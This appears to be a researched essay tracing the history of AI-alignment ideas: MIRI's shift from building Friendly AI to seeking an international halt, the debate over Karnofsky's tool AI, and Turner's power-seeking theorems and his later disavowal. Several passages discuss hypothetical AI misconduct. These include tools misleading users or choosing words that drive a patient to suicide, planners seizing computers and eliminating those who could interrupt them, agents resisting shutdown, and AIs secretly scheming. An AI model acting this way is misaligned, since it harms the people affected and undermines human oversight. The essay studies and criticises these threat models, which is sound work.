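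Other readers have tried to work out which parts are still useful. One reviewed the text chapter by chapter on LessWrong and thought the material on anthropomorphism was still relevant, though later blog posts mostly covered it. The same reader considered the chapter on goal systems a homemade version of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose under uncertainty. They thought the design itself was mostly premature speculation and the policy chapter was mostly wrong.

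Friendly AI's author seems a bit hard on the design. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell recommends building machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those are, and learn about them from human behavior. His proposal is different and has much better mathematics behind it, but it shares with Friendly AI the idea that an AI should regard its own view of what's good as possibly mistaken. Whether that idea is right doesn't depend on how Friendly AI's author feels about his early work.

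A notice in the text itself would still have helped. MIRI's reissue of *Creating Friendly AI* has the institute's new name on the cover, so it came out after the 2013 name change, but the opening pages don't warn readers that the author has abandoned the design. The wiki summary describes the design at length in the present tense and doesn't mention the change of view either. Yudkowsky knew how to do better, because according to the 2011 thread, another of his early texts, the Singularitarian Principles, had a big "obsolete" warning at the top.

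### What MIRI gave up, and when

In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name, web domain and annual conference to another organization, and it became MIRI the following month. MIRI still had the same goal, and its strategy for 2013 was to do less public outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research".

Yudkowsky still intended for his side to build friendly AI. *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by Open Philanthropy, which later funded MIRI, records his reasoning. He saw little sign that the rest of the world would make AI friendly, so he described MIRI's mission as "just go do it." He added that the work didn't necessarily have to happen in MIRI's basement, as long as the project doing it was careful enough.

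Earlier that year, though, he and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, had rewritten the bylaws. Under the new wording, MIRI would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. By 2013, building such an intelligence had therefore formally become a last resort, and Muehlhauser hoped it wouldn't be necessary.

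MIRI seems to have dropped the term "Friendly AI" next, without an announcement. The formal research agenda that Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein wrote for MIRI appeared in a 2017 book under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI described its goal as understanding how to "aim" future AI systems at known goals. By 2024 it was explaining to readers that people had initially called alignment "the Friendly AI problem". MIRI gave up very little by changing the name, since the problem stayed the same and the old name had made people think of a chatty robot.

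The research agenda involved a change of method. In 2001 Yudkowsky described the parts of a working mind. The agent foundations researchers asked more basic questions, because they didn't think anyone understood agents well enough to design one safely. They asked how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical facts it hasn't had time to work out, how it should reason about a world that contains it, when most theories treat the agent as separate from the world, and how it should choose when others can predict its choice. A MIRI employee later explained that the point was to understand how agency works, not to build an open-ended optimizer. By then MIRI also thought the first advanced AI should carry out a limited task instead of running the future. That change probably came between 2014 and 2017.

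In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a second research program that involved more engineering. The researchers hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the trial-and-error procedure that trains modern neural networks by adjusting millions of numbers at a time. In their view, gradient descent produces systems nobody understands, and they wanted foundations that would be transparent from the beginning. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to publish them, partly out of fear that the results would help people build more powerful AI.

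That program didn't last long. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He wasn't sure whether they had executed it badly, the domain was too hard, or the theory was flawed. Part of the reason for the change was that Soares thought the field was working to a deadline, and that a project moving too slowly should make way for something with a real chance of shaping the first powerful AI systems.

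In the 2020 statement, Soares was writing only about MIRI's 2017 program, which outsiders had mostly never seen, though people sometimes treat the statement as MIRI's confession that alignment research had failed. He still had some hope for the theory behind the program. Some staff left, and others stayed to rescue the work. In the same post, MIRI promoted new public research in the agent foundations tradition, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings.

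MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced the larger retreat in the January 2024 update. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Its first priority was now policy, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Public communication came second, as a way to reach that agreement, and research came third. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described this as a major shift in focus.

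Bourgon gave two main reasons. Technical progress had been poor, including at MIRI, and GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some staff more than they expected. The public had also been surprisingly receptive. An article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and at a Senate forum Bourgon heard the majority leader ask attendees for their probability of doom. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save anyone, but less unlikely than any other plan he knew of.

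Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a footnote. She agreed that MIRI could help with policy in the short term but thought its real advantage was in research, especially research that could inform safety standards. She also expected more from persuading AI companies than from regulation in the next few years. Soares and Yudkowsky, by contrast, both believed that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first make people smarter and let them work it out.

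MIRI still wants the outcome that Friendly AI was supposed to bring about, and wrote in the update that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. In 2024 it gave up hope of learning to build superintelligence safely before someone builds it unsafely. At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) reported that it was setting up new teams for the new strategy and had reserves for just over two years.

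### The textbook and the encyclopedia

The third edition of the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2009) by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes the 2008 book chapter in which Yudkowsky presented Friendly AI to a wider academic audience. Russell and Norvig explain that Yudkowsky wants friendliness, which they describe as "a desire not to harm humans", to be designed in from the start. He also wants designers to recognize that their designs may be flawed and that the robot will change over time. Russell and Norvig conclude that the challenge is one of mechanism design, by which they mean finding checks and balances under which AI systems can evolve, and utility functions that stay friendly as the systems change.

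This was a reasonable summary for 2009, when the institute was trying to design a Friendly AI, although the 2001 definition also required the AI to benefit people. The textbook's current edition, the fourth (2020), introduces the subject in its first chapter under a newer name, the "value alignment problem".

Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* quoted the older passage, from 2009, near the top in January 2013 and still does in 2026. The article's opening sentence used to define a friendly AI as one with a positive effect on humanity, and someone has since added "or at least align with human interests". The article still presents Friendly AI as an ongoing project, with research that "is focused on" bringing about good behavior in practice. Of its 24 numbered references, 20 date from 2014 or earlier and the newest is from 2020.

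The article does not mention MIRI's change of strategy, which has made one of its sentences false. It cites a 2010 law review article by John McGinnis, who proposed government support for friendly AI through expert panels like those of the National Institutes of Health. According to the false sentence, McGinnis notes that his proposal contrasts with that of MIRI, "which generally aims to avoid government involvement in friendly AI."

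That description of the institute's position was fair in 2010. An institute paper from around then argued that a treaty restricting AI would be difficult to enforce because AI's benefits and competitive advantages were so large, and that promoting Friendly AI was the better approach. Since 2024, MIRI's first priority has been to get governments to agree to such a restriction. McGinnis can't have written "MIRI" in 2010, when it was still called the Singularity Institute, so an editor must have updated the name later without updating the description of its position.

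Wikipedia's separate article on MIRI has the right information, including the 2024 update. Anyone who clicks through will find it, but the people most likely to rely on the Friendly AI article don't know there is anything to check.

### Arguing with a plan from 2013

Two of the recent critics who know MIRI's history best have been careful to direct their criticism at its past plans. A less careful critic could easily accuse MIRI today of trying to build the first superintelligence and take over the world with it. Wei Dai, who had opposed the institute's plan since 2004, argued in a 2025 LessWrong post that the plan of around 2013 was a bad one even given what people knew at the time, because a small team trying to build a world-altering AI would face safety problems that it couldn't even see. Another critic in the discussion, who began with "at that time", complained that MIRI had kept its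 research closed, trusted nobody else to build superintelligence, and planned for an AI-assisted act that would probably disempower some governments.

A more sympathetic reader also had this outdated picture. The reader was surprised by the news that Yudkowsky and Soares considered their past research a failure. The reader had thought the core of MIRI's strategy was still something like CEV, with decision theory and related mathematics as the technical groundwork, which would have been a decent description in 2013.

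MIRI's position since then makes the accusation hard to sustain. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would be catastrophic no matter who did it, themselves included. Critics of MIRI's current strategy raise different questions. One commenter on its 2025 fundraiser, for example, asked for concrete reasons why a rational donor should choose MIRI over other organizations working on similar problems.

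Critics can still use material from before 2024. Early plans are fair evidence of where a movement came from, and according to MIRI's own history, it began by trying to speed up AI. Such plans may also be evidence of the founders' judgment. Ben Garfinkel argued this in 2022 in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which counted Yudkowsky's early writings as part of Yudkowsky's track record. Garfinkel later thought he should have either dropped his overall claim about how far people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

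The discussion of Dai's post turned to the same issue. One participant thought that Yudkowsky had been seriously wrong several times in a row, first about intelligence producing morality and then about building a sovereign AI, so his next plan, the limited Task AGI, was more likely to be seriously wrong too. Another replied that this argument proves too much. Many people are overconfident about their homemade encryption schemes, they said, but that doesn't mean an expert can never know that a system is secure.

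The reply is right that a record of overconfidence can't refute a particular argument, but it doesn't fully answer the worry. Cryptographers can point to systems that have survived decades of attack, and nobody can point to a similar record for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's "different person" remark doesn't settle it either. People do change a great deal after 21, his age in 2001, but he was in his thirties when he told a funder that the mission was to just go and do it.

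The opinions he gave up were that intelligence brings morality, that Friendliness would take little effort to add, and that regulation was a bad idea. All three made building AI look safer than he later thought it was. They are a good reason to distrust his confidence, but they don't suggest that he errs toward pessimism, so they are less useful to critics who think he is too gloomy now.

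## Tool AI: a critic's proposal, his change of mind and its return

Tool AI began as a criticism of the Friendly AI project. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute was working toward a dangerous kind of AI and had overlooked a much safer kind, tool AI. Four years later he announced that he had changed his mind about the risks of AI, but he did not entirely give up on tool AI.

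### The 2012 argument

Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. Suppose the fastest route takes 30 minutes and another takes 34 but passes a bakery. Google Maps recommends the first, but a user who wants bread can take the second. A self-driving car that only minimized travel time would take the first route even if its passenger wanted bread.

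In Karnofsky's scheme, tools and agents both first calculate which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool describes it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the step that follows and choose which kind of system to build. IBM's Watson, for example, competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have displayed its top answers with their scores. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone, since it has no goal that a trick would serve.

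Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents*, posted a few days later, applied the scheme to a request to prevent human suffering. The AI might come up with two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, whereas a tool shows people both plans and they presumably pick the second.

Karnofsky thought tool AI was different from *oracle AI*, which only answers questions and which the institute had already discussed. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was a dangerous agent locked in a box. On another interpretation, it was an agent that wanted to answer helpfully, and its goals would be about as hard to design as Friendliness. His tool wouldn't want anything. One reader insisted that "oracle" had always had the second meaning, and Yudkowsky classed tool AI as a kind of oracle. The disagreement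 was partly about words and partly about whether a program can plan extremely well without anything like a goal.

If advanced AI can be built as a tool, the institute had much less reason for alarm. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even for a Friendly AI whose design a hundred brilliant experts had checked, because nobody would have tested it. With a tool, people could experiment first. They could also ask the tool how to make an agent safe, and its help might make all the earlier theory unnecessary. He thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, since practically all software could run as one. He complained that the institute assumed its AI would be an agent, and concluded that the institute's work would increase the risk of extinction if it affected that risk at all.

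Karnofsky anticipated three replies:

- An AI that improves itself might inevitably become an agent. He suggested running the process for a fixed number of rounds and having it produce a new tool.
- A tool might need to act in order to collect data. He thought it could work with the data it had and recommend what people should collect next.
- Someone might build an agent anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would ignore Friendliness theory too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

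The last answer weakens the institute's argument but does little to support tool AI, because if reckless people build agents, everyone else's restraint may not help.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had read a draft of the post. He admitted that the institute had no clear written answer to the argument about tools. Yudkowsky supplied one in June 2012.

Much of Yudkowsky's reply defended the institute. He argued that making a superhuman planner safe takes nearly the same skills whether it acts or only advises, so the institute's work would be useful either way. He also denied that tool AI was so obvious that ignoring it was negligent, since Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and other famous AI researchers hadn't proposed it either. He disputed the claim that software normally just gives advice, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their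 fuel mix without anyone's approval.

His more important argument is about safety. He split Karnofsky's imaginary planner into four parts that nobody knew how to build: one to understand what the user wants, one to predict the consequences of actions, one to find good plans without checking every possibility, and one to explain the chosen plan. The explanation matters because human approval only protects people who understand what they are approving. The only justification available for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein, humans couldn't work out whether the protein would fold as predicted.

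Programmers could try to fix this by having the tool prefer plans that its users will understand and predict correctly. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how that might go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient kills himself, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct. The AI only displayed text, but it is an agent in the relevant sense because it chose the text for what would happen after someone read it.

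The summary might also be misleading. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* credits Armstrong with the point that a tool might leave out a plan's worst drawback or describe the plan as attractively as possible. In the example about suffering, a tool could accurately describe the first plan as ending all disease within a week.

Karnofsky replied that programmers had dealt with this sort of problem many times. Google Maps doesn't think like a person, yet people understand its directions. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps is far simpler than a human-level mind, and pointed to the program that won Netflix's million-dollar contest for predicting film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, which made its predictions much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its creators had good ways of explaining them. They didn't settle the question, which later became important to Karnofsky.

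Nick Bostrom covered oracles and tools in the same chapter of *Superintelligence*. He thought people could confine an oracle fairly easily and check some of its answers with little effort, but that a working oracle would give its owner immense power. In passages that Gwern quotes, he worried that a tool for solving very hard problems would have to plan its own search for a solution. A clever enough plan might begin with getting more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Bostrom preferred that programmers build an agent on purpose rather than get one by accident, because they could then see more easily what it was aiming at.

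This argument works only if the software carries out its search plan without asking. Karnofsky's tool wasn't supposed to do that, and a route planner has no means of seizing computers. The argument is stronger for systems that learn how to search during training, because no programmer has written a separate "execute" step that someone could remove.

Armstrong added a simpler argument in 2014, in *Tools want to become agents*. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses only the resources they have, one of those resources is the AI itself, which may be smarter than anyone else available. The best plan will then often be to let the AI handle the task.

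### Why people would build agents anyway

Even if tools are safe, people may not want them. Gwern makes two arguments for this, one about economics and one about intelligence.

The economic argument is that humans are slow. If a person's review takes half the time for each decision, making the AI infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed. A stock-trading firm that kept its human reviewers would lose to one that didn't. Humans can also make the results worse. In a form of chess where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the human on the other side had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

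Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, and which experiment to try next. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. There is also a short proof that agents perform at least as well as tools. An agent can choose only to give advice, so it can do everything a tool can. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is a bad idea, and it does not address safety.

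Gwern doubts that even Google Maps is a tool. Google is presumably always testing changes on its users to increase usage and advertising revenue. When drivers follow the directions, they also change the traffic, and so the data the program gets next. Gwern calls Google Maps a "secret agent". That stretches the word "agent", but whether something is a tool does depend partly on what people do with its output.

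The economic argument has held up very well. Companies have connected large language models to web browsers and other software and sold them as agents, because customers would rather have a task done than get advice about it. The argument about intelligence has a more mixed record, since these models learn an enormous amount just by predicting text. One computer scientist replied to Gwern that most of the intelligence, even in agents, would come from large predictive models. Companies have since used a lot of trial-and-error training to make those models better at reasoning, which is closer to what Gwern expected.

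### What Karnofsky took back in 2016

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), Karnofsky explained how he had gone from skeptic to advocate of work on AI risk. He had been puzzled that so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that they had strong reasons they weren't bothering to share, and that the difference between tools and agents was "a strong candidate for such a reason". He dropped this guess after getting to know AI researchers, seeing how they received Bostrom's book, and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He now thought no academic field had the relevant expertise.

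Karnofsky didn't say in the blog post whether he still believed in tool AI. He addressed that question in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, the personal Google document that the post summarizes, where he made three further points about tools.

First, he hadn't seen any AI researchers answer Bostrom with an argument like his, which made him think it less likely that the distinction "was important at all". Second, he had learned more about how people were building AI. With reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for successful behavior, it might be much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning (the use of large neural networks) also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reached its answers. In 2012 he had thought these difficulties possible but unlikely.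 He added that he didn't mean the tool approach had no potential, only that he saw "a greater risk that this approach will prove infeasible".

Karnofsky became less confident that the distinction between tools and agents matters and that anyone can build a powerful tool AI. He didn't reject the distinction or say that a tool AI, if someone built one, would be as dangerous as an agent. He disowned the proposal only in the broad sense that he publicly lowered his support for it.

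Some of Karnofsky's reasons for changing his mind are better than others. The researchers' silence is strong evidence that the tool argument wasn't what had kept them from worrying, but weak evidence about whether tools are safer, because he had just concluded that most of them hadn't thought much about the subject. His point about reinforcement learning bears directly on tools, and later events have partly supported it. He was right to worry about transparency. But the first general-purpose AI systems to reach a mass audience were chatbots that answered questions, which were closer to what he expected in 2012 than to what he feared in 2016. Useful general agents came a few years later.

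### Citations without the sequel

People kept repeating a false story that CEV's author had disowned it. Tool AI's author did change his mind, but people seldom mention it.

An update at the top of Karnofsky's 2012 post, added that September, points readers to the institute's replies. As of May 2024, the post had no similar notice about his 2016 change of mind. LessWrong's *Tool AI*, an encyclopedia entry last edited in January 2025, covers only his proposal and Yudkowsky's response, in nearly the same words as an older version. The site's entry on Karnofsky features the post prominently, noting that it became LessWrong's most-upvoted article up to that time. The entry mentions that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, but it doesn't discuss his change of mind either. Gwern cites what Karnofsky wrote about tools in 2011 and 2012, but not the later document. The EA Forum, a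 site for people interested in effective altruism, describes tool AI as a possible "solution (or dissolution)" of the alignment problem and refers readers to Bostrom's chapter.

Even people who know that Karnofsky changed his mind can have trouble finding his explanation. In late 2021 a LessWrong reader asked how his objections had held up. Someone replied that he had obviously changed his mind, and vaguely remembered him writing about why, but couldn't immediately find the text.

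The omission probably does little harm. Most of these pages cite the 2012 post for a definition, and several also cover the main objections. But their readers miss Karnofsky's point about transparency, which is more useful than knowing how he felt about his old post.

### The revival

Several people have since adopted non-agentic AI as a goal. In May 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed building "AI scientists" that would answer questions without acting. The title of a LessWrong post about the proposal describes him as arguing for tool AI and a ban on "executive AI". In 2025 Bengio and colleagues developed the idea into a research plan for what they call Scientist AI, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on it. The same year Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Keep the Future Human*, which argues that governments should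 prevent the development of autonomous, superhuman general AI and encourage powerful tools instead. The vocabulary has also spread to economics. RAND, an American research organization, modeled a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and compared it with an "Agent World", in which AI can do tasks by itself at least as well as humans and can copy itself.

Bengio and Aguirre see companies building agents and want them to build something else. Karnofsky's argument started from the opposite view, that software naturally comes as a tool. He lost confidence in that view a decade ago, and AI companies have since made it hard to hold, which is a problem for anyone who still relies on it to argue that advanced AI will be safe. Bengio and Aguirre don't rely on it, so his change of mind about it doesn't affect their case. His later worry that powerful tools may be infeasible does matter to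 their case, especially to Bengio's.

Scientist AI has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories. Suppose it assigns a 70% chance to a patient having one disease and 30% to another, and a drug works in 90% of cases of the first and 20% of the second. It would report a 69% chance of success (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2), and the doctor would decide what to do.

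This is a better answer to Yudkowsky's example than anything in the 2012 post. An AI that reports how likely something is to be true, without considering what the patient will do with the answer, has no reason to talk him into suicide. But if its designers check its predictions after people have acted on them, self-fulfilling predictions will look accurate, and training will reward them. The designers could avoid this by training it only on events its answers couldn't have influenced.

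Bostrom's objection is harder to answer. Finding good theories is a difficult search, and a system that gets very good at it may learn to plan. Designing the two components to be non-agentic doesn't guarantee that they will be non-agentic after training. Gwern's argument about intelligence also still applies, because a scientist who can't run experiments learns more slowly than one who can.

Bengio and his colleagues partly answer the economic argument by suggesting that Scientist AI be used as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the chance is too high. Companies would have less reason to remove an automatic check, because it doesn't slow the agent down as a human reviewer would. But the guardrail would have to be able to predict the consequences of a very capable agent's actions.

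Aguirre answers that if agents win because competition rewards them, governments can change the rules for all the competitors at once. He would limit the computing power that developers may use to train and run AI, and he is mainly concerned with systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, so his proposal would allow it. Such rules are harder to pass now that many businesses depend on agents, but not impossible, since governments began to ban leaded petrol when it was in use all over the world.

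Bengio's plan may need something like Aguirre's. Karnofsky liked the fact that a programmer could replace "do it" with "display it" in an agent. The reverse change is just as easy, as Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, suggested to him in 2011. Anyone with access to a superhuman question-answerer could write a short program that repeatedly asks it which action would best achieve some goal and then carries out the answer. A safe design can't prevent that, so someone would also have to control who uses the tool and what they connect it to.

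## The power-seeking theorems: a result its author calls correct and irrelevant

Bostrom's worry that a tool might start by acquiring more computers depends on an older idea called *instrumental convergence*. AIs with very different goals might all seek power and resist shutdown, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources and hardly any can be reached by a machine that is switched off. Steve Omohundro argued for this informally in 2008, and skeptics have replied that its proponents are projecting human instincts onto machines.

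Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, tried to settle the question mathematically and proved a version of the claim. A few years later he decided that the proof had almost nothing to do with alignment, and he said so at the top of the blog post that explained it. Philosophers still dispute the theorem.

### The mathematics

The theorems are about *Markov decision processes*, which are simple models of an agent making choices. The agent is in one of a finite number of *states*. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the screen. In each state the agent picks an *action*, and the next state depends only on the current state and that action. A *reward function* gives every state a number, and a *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later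 rewards count for less. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy collects more total discounted reward.

Power, in ordinary speech, is roughly the ability to get what you want, whatever that happens to be. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this into a formula. Let V(s) be the most discounted reward that any policy can collect starting from state s, and let R(s) be the reward for s itself. Then

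power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where the average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't do anything about it. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot stands in a hallway with two doors. The left door shuts it down permanently. The right door leads to a lobby, from which it can go to the kitchen, the library or the garden, and it stays forever in whichever it picks. We don't know the robot's reward function, so we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

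After shutdown the robot gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2, so the shutdown state's power is 1/2. From the lobby the robot can pick the best of three rooms. The largest of *n* such reward draws averages *n*/(*n* + 1), so the lobby's power is 3/4.

If the robot cares a lot about the distant future, its brief visit to the lobby hardly matters, and the best door is the one that leads to the highest reward it can get forever. The robot can stay forever in four places, counting shutdown, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best for a quarter of reward functions, and the right door is best for three quarters. This is true for any continuous distribution, as long as every reward is drawn from it independently. If the lobby had 99 rooms, the right door would be best for 99% of reward functions.

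Real designers don't choose rewards at random, and the published theorems don't assume that they do. The theorems define "most" differently, by considering the ways to reassign any given reward function's values among the states. If the four final states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18.

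The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutdown best and swaps the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen. The kitchen is now best, so the robot should take the right door. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so there can't be more that favor shutdown than favor the right door. The same argument works whenever we can relabel the states so that everything possible after one action is also possible after the other. The states with more options then have at least as much power under most reshufflings. With some further conditions on what the agent can reach by other routes, going to them is also optimal at least as often.

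The shutdown result applies to agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, and most environments have many other places to end up, so under most reward functions the agent does better by staying on. In Pac-Man, a ghost sends the player to one "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Pac-Man therefore does better by avoiding the ghost under most reward functions, even though very few of them resemble the game's real score.

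This isn't true by definition, since gaining power can waste time. In one small example in the paper, an agent chooses between a state with a power of 3/4 and another with a power of 2/3. The more powerful state leads to every destination the other one does, plus one more, but it is a longer route to the two they share. It is the better choice for only a third of reward functions.

Turner and colleagues were fairly careful about what they had shown. The agents in their theorems can see everything and always act optimally, unlike any real AI. They conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They also stated that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

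### The notice

Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains an early version of the theorems with examples such as tic-tac-toe. On 16 May 2023 he added a notice at the top, calling the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He complained that it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do when people train AI. He expected it to harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*. He wanted anyone who would read only one of his alignment posts to read the 2022 one.

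His reason concerns how reinforcement learning changes a neural network. After each attempt, the training program adjusts the network's connections to make its behavior in that attempt more or less likely. In the simplest methods, doubling the reward doubles the adjustment. Turner therefore compares reward to a learning rate, the setting that controls how much a network changes after each example. He also describes reward as a chisel that carves circuits into the network.

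A developer might train a robot to clean a park by giving it a point for each piece of litter it puts in a bin. When the robot drops a can in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it do that. This might be a desire for a clean park, a habit of moving toward shiny objects, or a tendency to copy a man in an orange vest. A robot that cared only about points would also do well, but training doesn't require the robot to care about points or even know they exist.

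This is a serious problem for anyone using the theorems to predict what trained AIs will do. The theorems count reward functions according to which policy is best for each. If a trained network doesn't adopt its reward function as its goal, reward functions are the wrong thing to count. A designer might choose one of the 18 reward functions for which our robot should take the right door, and the robot might still learn to use whichever door is nearest.

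Turner had heard much of this before. In an earlier forum debate, the AI researcher Richard Ngo told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex. Turner replied that a physicist can learn a lot by treating a cow as a sphere. Ngo answered that Turner's cow also had infinite weight, so Turner seemed to be predicting that it would roll downhill but was really predicting that it would swallow the hill. Ngo also pointed out that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the available reward functions. Turner later added a note to the thread admitting that Ngo had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been a serious error.

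In the same note, though, he wrote that the theorems still offer an interesting result about the goals an agent uses internally to make plans. This exception is important because if an AI does end up caring about outcomes in the world, for whatever reason, Turner's point about reward doesn't settle whether most such goals would give it a reason to stay on.

### How much did he take back?

Turner's notice clearly calls the result correct but irrelevant, though his other statements differ on how irrelevant it is. On his website, he writes that he still likes the first paper, is proud of it, and thinks it was well written within its scope. He also thinks it makes the mistake about reward "super strongly". He prefers the 2022 sequel he wrote with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which he thinks might apply to realistic agents.

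The sequel drops the assumption that agents are optimal and requires only that they be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect them from one set of outcomes to another. Agents that pick a few plans at random and carry out the best one are retargetable, and so are many that settle for a good enough plan. The sequel also gives a stronger bound. If there are *n* separate ways to redirect an agent away from shutdown, then at least *n* times as many settings favor staying on as favor shutting down. Our robot can be redirected to three rooms, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

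The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. Suppose an agent gets points for the items it holds at the end, and it can have either a key from the first room or a sword from a few rooms away, but not both. If the key is worth more, the agent has no reason to leave the first room. Swapping the two values makes it leave, but only if it explores well enough to have found the sword. An early deep-learning system called DQN never got out of the first room, so no choice of points could make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods produce more retargetable agents, and that power-seeking should therefore become more common as AI improves.

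That inference still requires the reward to have a fairly predictable effect on what the agent ends up wanting, which they label speculation. An early footnote in the paper already gives Turner's objection that capable training methods don't necessarily produce networks best understood as optimizing their reward. Anyone who read the sequel closely in 2022 could have learned of his doubts months before he put the notice on his blog post.

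By 2024 he was harsher, estimating in a memo for a retreat that he had "misdirected thousands of hours" on proving power-seeking theorems because of the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. He joked that he was an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers on them, and listed the sequel as one.

The memo is mostly about a different counting argument, that training will probably produce AIs that secretly scheme against people because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. Turner replies with the example of a neural network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers (counting from 0000), so a vast number of functions fit all the examples, and virtually all of them get most other sums wrong. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would fail almost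 every new problem, but it learned to add.

This is a strong objection to treating "most reward functions" as a probability. In the hallway example, 18 of the 24 reshufflings favor the right door, but that doesn't mean a real robot has a 75% chance of taking it. Somebody chose the robot's reward function, and the training process makes some behaviors more likely than others. The 2021 version of the first paper says in a footnote that some reshufflings may be more likely in practice than others, and its discussion section notes that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner's later criticism shows how much those caveats matter.

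Still, "irrelevant" seems slightly too strong to me for the theorems, if not for the post. In their introduction, Turner and colleagues were answering people who thought that worries about power-seeking came purely from imagining AIs as human, and the theorems are a good answer to them. The robot in the hallway has no survival instinct, yet staying on is the best way to achieve most of the goals we could give it. This leaves open whether a trained AI will have such a goal, but the skeptics were wrong about where the worry came from.

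### A useful paper for persuading people

Turner has doubted the theorems' importance since at least 2022, when he reflected on his doctorate and wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. He asked readers to imagine someone saying, years later, that alignment might never have been solved without his work on the subject, which he didn't find believable.

Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who posts on the forum as Vika, thought it plausible that people might build on his definitions to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or only a safe amount of it. She also told him the work was useful for convincing machine learning researchers that alignment is hard. She had often sent colleagues to his paper, especially those working on reinforcement learning, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than Omohundro's essay.

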